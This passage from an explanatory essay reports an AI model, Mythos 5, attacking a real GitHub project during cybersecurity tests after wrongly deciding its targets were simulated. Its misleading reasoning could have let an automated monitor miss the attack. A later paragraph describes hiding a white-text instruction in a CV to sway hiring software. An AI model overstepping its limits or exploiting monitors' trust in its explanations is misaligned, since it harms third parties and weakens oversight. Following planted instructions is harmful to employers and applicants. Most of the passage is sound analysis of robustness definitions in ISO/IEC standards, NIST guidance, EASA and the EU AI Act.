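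Other models did better in at least one version of the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. These rates cover one dangerous moment, so they don't show how often any model would attack in normal use. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

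Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that the reasons it gave were invalid. Its behaviour might seem less worrying if it really believed this, but they advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The Indian Express cautions that the findings come only from cybersecurity tests, and that a model that suspects a simulation may act differently from one that doesn't.

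In the mission-level view, the model is only one part of the system under test. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it has strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. But monitoring can fail along with the model. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that relies on the model's own explanation is a weak backup for this kind of failure. Blocking internet access is more reliable because it still works when the explanation is wrong.

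## The definitions used in standards and law

A company that sells software for aircraft or for hiring staff may have to satisfy an official definition of robustness. Several of these definitions share the wording of one international standard, and that wording fits both insensitivity and acceptable worst-case performance.

### A sentence with two readings

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard for AI terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". If "its level" means the level the system normally reaches, this is insensitivity, and detector A meets the definition because it misses 12% of pedestrians in all weathers. If "its level" means the level the system is supposed to reach, this is acceptable worst-case performance.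 With a 10% limit on missed pedestrians, A fails and detector B passes, because B misses between 2% and 8%.

The verb "maintain" favours the first reading, since a system can only maintain a level it has already reached. But a buyer who found the sentence in a contract would probably expect that level to be adequate. On either reading, "any circumstances" cannot be taken literally, since no camera-based detector can find pedestrians when mud covers its lens.

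The US standards institute NIST uses a milder definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", a phrase from another ISO/IEC document. NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people.

The two requirements can conflict. If a program for reading adults' X-rays receives a child's X-ray and declines to give a diagnosis, it fails to perform its task but avoids a confident mistake. A tester who measured only the drop in performance would give it a lower score for declining. NIST sets no limit for either the drop in performance or the harm.

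### The draft tests for neural networks

ISO and IEC have developed more specific guidance for neural networks in the 24029 series. Part 2, from 2023, covers mathematical proofs. Part 3 covers statistical tests, and ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of it in December 2025. The draft repeats the general definition and then describes narrower properties that testers can examine:

- Stability: the output stays the same under a specified perturbation. For example, a tester swaps neighbouring letters in a text and checks whether the model's answer changes.
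- Sensitivity: the output, or the model's confidence in it, stays within set limits when the input changes.
- Relevance: the inputs that influence the output are ones that a person would accept as good reasons for it.
- Reachability: an agent under the network's control can or can't end up in a specified set of states.

Stability and sensitivity are both forms of insensitivity, despite the second one's name. One test in the draft, unlike the rest, can detect excessive invariance. The tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a sentiment model becomes more confident that the text is positive. A model that ignored the phrase would fail. However, the draft also allows a weaker version that only requires the model's confidence not to fall too far, so a model that ignores its input would pass.

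Reachability is closer to the worst-case definition because the tester can specify states that the agent must avoid, such as a collision, and then follow whole sequences of actions. Random trials can easily miss a dangerous sequence. An agent that chooses among four actions ten times has 1,048,576 possible sequences, and 10,000 trials would cover less than 1% of them. ISO/IEC therefore recommend statistical tests of reachability only when the output space is small enough and testers can try enough sequences.

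Testers also have to define the network's domain, the range of inputs its developers intend it to handle. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within that range, and out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions beyond it. For a system that transcribes German as people speak it in Germany, background noise is in-domain and Austrian German is out-of-domain. Users can learn from a test with Austrian speakers what to expect in Austria, though the test doesn't make the system suitable for use there.

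A different mix of familiar inputs can also affect performance. In one of the draft's examples, developers expect equal numbers of men and women to use a speech system, but 80% of its users are men. If the system gets 10% of men's words wrong and 4% of women's, its overall error rate rises from 7% to 8.8%, even though it treats each speaker as before. A drop test would detect this change, but the error rate in the worst group would stay at 10%.

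The draft classifies such cases inconsistently. It presents this example as out-of-domain but later discusses distribution shift under in-domain robustness. The label alone is ambiguous, so a developer who reports a result should describe the shift itself.

### Three thresholds

ISO/IEC describe three ways to decide whether a network is robust. Each requires the developer to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and context, and the network passes if its result is lower:

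- Performance drop: the difference between performance in expected and unexpected conditions.
- Test failures: the percentage of test cases in which the network doesn't respond to a perturbation as it should.
- Violation probability: the estimated probability that the network breaks a specified robustness property.

Detector A misses 12% of pedestrians in all conditions, so it passes the drop test with any limit above zero. Between clear weather and fog, B's miss rate rises by 6 percentage points and C's by 19. With a limit of 5 points, only A counts as robust, although it is by far the worst of the three in clear weather.

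The result also depends on how testers group the conditions. If they pool rain, night, glare and fog in proportion to how often each occurs, C misses 1.8% of pedestrians, less than 1 point more than in clear weather, and B misses 4.7%, 2.7 points more than in clear weather. With a limit of 1 point, C would pass and B would fail, because fog makes up only a thirtieth of the pool. To prevent this, the draft requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and to compare the results for each part of the domain with its own threshold. They also have to test meaningful combinations, which for a car might include fog at night.

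ISO/IEC distinguish performance, which is how well a system works in typical conditions, from robustness, which is how that performance changes in unusual ones. Detector A would fail a separate requirement to miss no more than 5% of pedestrians in clear weather. But the draft sets no minimum performance, so a certificate that covered only the drop test could correctly describe A as robust.

A buyer can combine the two properties to get a worst-case guarantee. For example, requiring a miss rate of at most 5% in clear weather and a rise of less than 5 points in other conditions keeps the rate below 10%. However, B fails this test because its miss rate rises by 6 points, even though it never exceeds 8%. A buyer who cares only about the 10% limit should test for that directly.

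The other two thresholds can serve either definition, depending on whether the developer counts every changed answer as a failure or every missed pedestrian.

The draft also suggests treating low entropy as a sign of robustness, but this has a serious weakness, because a confidently mistaken model also has low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two answers, the entropy is 1 bit if the model gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99%, whether that answer is right or wrong. For adversarial attacks, the draft uses a better measure, the misclassification rate under attacks of limited size, which counts confident mistakes.

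The draft also allows organisational measures, which brings it closer to the mission-level view. If a network hands control to an operator when it receives unfamiliar input, testers can assess how well the network recognises such input, but they would also need to test the operator.

After release, the developer regularly collects data from real use and applies the same thresholds again, more often if the risks are high. If a network keeps learning, testers have to assess it on the old data as well as the new, because it may have got worse at what it could already do.

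Part 3 was still a draft on 28 April 2026. The catalogue entry *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* from Serbia's standards institute (ISS) lists its status on that date as 40.60, which means that voting on the draft had closed.

### Stability and adverse conditions in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates two properties that the general ISO/IEC definition combines. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning has one objective for the stability of a trained model and another for its robustness in adverse conditions. Stability concerns small input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the model's intended operating conditions. Robustness in adverse conditions concerns harder cases, including rare combinations at the edges of the intended conditions and inputs from outside them.

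A model can meet one objective and fail the other. Suppose a network locates the runway in a camera image. Sensor noise hardly affects its output, but when the sun is low and the runway is wet, its estimate of the runway's position is 50 metres too far left. The network would pass noise tests, and only a test with low sun and a wet runway would reveal the error. An applicant therefore can't use good results for small disturbances as evidence about severe ones.

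The agency has a separate objective for the stability of the learning algorithm, that is, whether training on slightly different data would produce a similar model. This is close to the statisticians' original concern with small changes in a dataset.

In November 2025 the agency opened a public consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). It intends the specifications to help the aviation industry meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

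### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. These include software for hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft remain under their own safety laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a carmaker's pedestrian detector.

Article 15 doesn't define robustness. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, reproduces the article in a guide for companies. The paragraphs that matter most here are:

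- Paragraph 1: a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle.
- Paragraph 4: it must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans can contribute to this.
- Paragraph 5: it must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance, for example with adversarial inputs or poisoned training data.

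Paragraph 1 contains elements of both definitions. "Appropriate level" implies a threshold, and "consistently" implies insensitivity, but mainly to the passage of time. Hiring software that wrongly rejected 15% of qualified applicants every year would be consistent, but its performance would not be at an appropriate level. Software that wrongly rejected 3% of qualified applicants with typed applications and 9% of those with scanned ones could also be consistent if neither rate worsened over the years. Because it implies a threshold, the paragraph is closer to acceptable worst-case performance than the ISO/IEC drop test is, but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

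Paragraph 4 sets a different standard, "as resilient as possible". Taken literally, this requires the best achievable result, as minimax does. A developer could always add another backup, but Article 8 limits the requirement by allowing developers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art.

The Act and the ISO/IEC draft also differ on adversarial inputs, which the Act classifies under cybersecurity and the draft under in-domain robustness. A company with separate robustness and security teams needs to make sure that one of them tests for these attacks.

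Recital 75, which explains the reasons for these rules, mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters anomalies or leaves predetermined limits. These mechanisms and the backup plans in paragraph 4 reflect a form of the mission-level view.

### The Spanish guide

AESIA's guide isn't binding, but it gives companies much more detail about what to do. A developer sets robustness objectives and metrics, plans and runs experiments, and compares the results with the objectives. If robustness is insufficient, the developer changes the system or the tests and repeats the process.

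The documentation must give minimum acceptable values for each metric. When the system can't guarantee these values, the developer has to provide a way to alert a human operator, to interrupt the system, or both. If nobody responds to an alert within a safe time, the system should shut down automatically. The guide thus requires both a minimum level of performance and a plan for what happens below it, whereas a drop test requires neither.

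The guide uses the same list of properties as the ISO/IEC series but interprets some of them more loosely. Its interpretation of stability, for example, allows the output to change in a controlled way. Its example for sensitivity is an insulin pump that has to keep its doses within the manufacturer's recommended limits, which restricts the dose itself rather than how much the dose changes.

Another example is software that helps police identify false crime reports. Its most serious error is to classify a true report as false. The testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, change 5% of the words at random, and examine how the software responds. A program that called every report false would pass a test that only checked whether its answers changed, so the developer also needs the accuracy tests that the agency covers in a companion guide. Someone also has to check that the random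 changes haven't altered a report's meaning, since replacing a word like "not" could reverse it.

AESIA asks developers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness. A local test covers changes to particular inputs, such as rotating a picture of a car by 5 degrees. Global robustness is a guarantee over all valid inputs, which is much harder to obtain. According to the guide, the more precise proof methods don't scale to large networks, and approximate methods may fail to prove a property that the network has. For many products, developers will therefore be able to verify global robustness only partly.

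### Missing numbers and a delayed standard

None of these texts gives a figure for acceptable robustness. Tamponi and colleagues made this a central criticism of the AI Act in 2025. They asked what must stay stable and against which changes, and objected that Article 15 sets general objectives without metrics or limits, which leaves companies to interpret the law themselves. They doubted that the planned standards would be detailed enough to help, because the standards were meant for all sectors. The only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of test methods for neural networks, and copyright restricted access to it.

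The ISO/IEC draft supports much of this criticism. It requires a threshold and a justification, but it can hardly specify the threshold's value because it covers every kind of neural network.

Tamponi and colleagues propose adding sector-specific standards to the general ones. A standard for CT scans, for example, could require tests with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. They also want a shared collection of methods and benchmarks that developers could add to as they learn. This would leave less room for convenient choices, although the writers of the CT standard would still have to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable.

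Tamponi and colleagues argue that all the definitions they review are based on stability of performance. If sector standards were based only on that principle, they would list the right perturbations and limit the drop in performance, but a system like detector A could still pass. The standards also need to set a minimum level of performance. Tamponi and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere, when they describe robustness as maintaining "adequate" predictive ability.

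The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, citing the late preparation of standards as one of the reasons. The rules for systems in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring software, were originally due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

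The European standard on robustness is at an early stage. In December 2025 AESIA still expected Part 2 of the 18229 series to cover both robustness and accuracy. By July 2026 Part 2 was about transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed no part on robustness among the major projects. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of a separate Part 5 on robustness. DIN gives the same date for Part 4, on accuracy. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency, so searching for the standard by title may lead to the wrong document.

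In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, made an exceptional decision to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final vote on drafts already approved in a public enquiry. That decision predates the separate project on robustness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after publication and, if it accurately reflects the law, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. If no robustness standard has been listed by December 2027, companies will have to show in some other way that they comply with Article 15.

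### Passing one text and failing another

The same product can pass under one text and fail under another. In an invented example, a developer of hiring software promises to wrongly reject no more than 10% of qualified applicants, which serves as its minimum value under the Spanish guide. For the ISO/IEC drop test, the developer sets a limit of 5 points between typed and scanned applications.

| System | Wrong rejections, typed | Wrong rejections, scanned | Drop below 5 points? | Always within 10%? |
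|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3% | 9% | No | Yes |
| 3, model alone | 3% | 25% | No | No |
| 3, with a person reading scans | 3% | 4.4% | Yes | Yes |

System 1 passes the drop test but fails the Spanish minimum, while system 2 does the reverse. System 2 would be easier to defend under Article 15, because it's hard to call system 1's 15% rate appropriate when another product does better on every kind of application.

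System 3 passes only if the test includes its fallback. The software recognises 98% of scanned applications and sends them to a person, who wrongly rejects 4% of the qualified applicants. The model handles the remaining 2% and wrongly rejects 25% of the qualified applicants among them. The overall wrongful rejection rate for scans is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 25, or about 4.4%. Article 15 allows such backup plans, and the ISO/IEC draft allows organisational measures. A test of the trained model alone, like those in the aviation agency's concept paper, would still show the 25% rate.

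Under the ISO/IEC draft, the developer specifies which perturbations the system should withstand, but paragraph 5 of Article 15 of the Act requires every high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its output. A developer who tested only typed and scanned documents could therefore satisfy the draft for that difference in format and still violate paragraph 5. For example, an applicant might change the software's output by hiding an instruction to accept the application in white text on a white page.

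A system can also comply at first and fail later. Suppose a new style of CV raises system 2's rate of wrong rejections on scans from 9% to 13%. The original test results would still be correct for the applications tested, but the system would no longer meet its minimum value. Under the Spanish guide, it should then alert an operator or stop.

If the software stops, it can't wrongly reject more applicants, and refusing a scan it can't read may even count as correct behaviour under the IEEE's software definition. The employer still has to find someone to read the applications. If nobody reads them, qualified applicants lose their chance of a job, just as if the software had rejected them.
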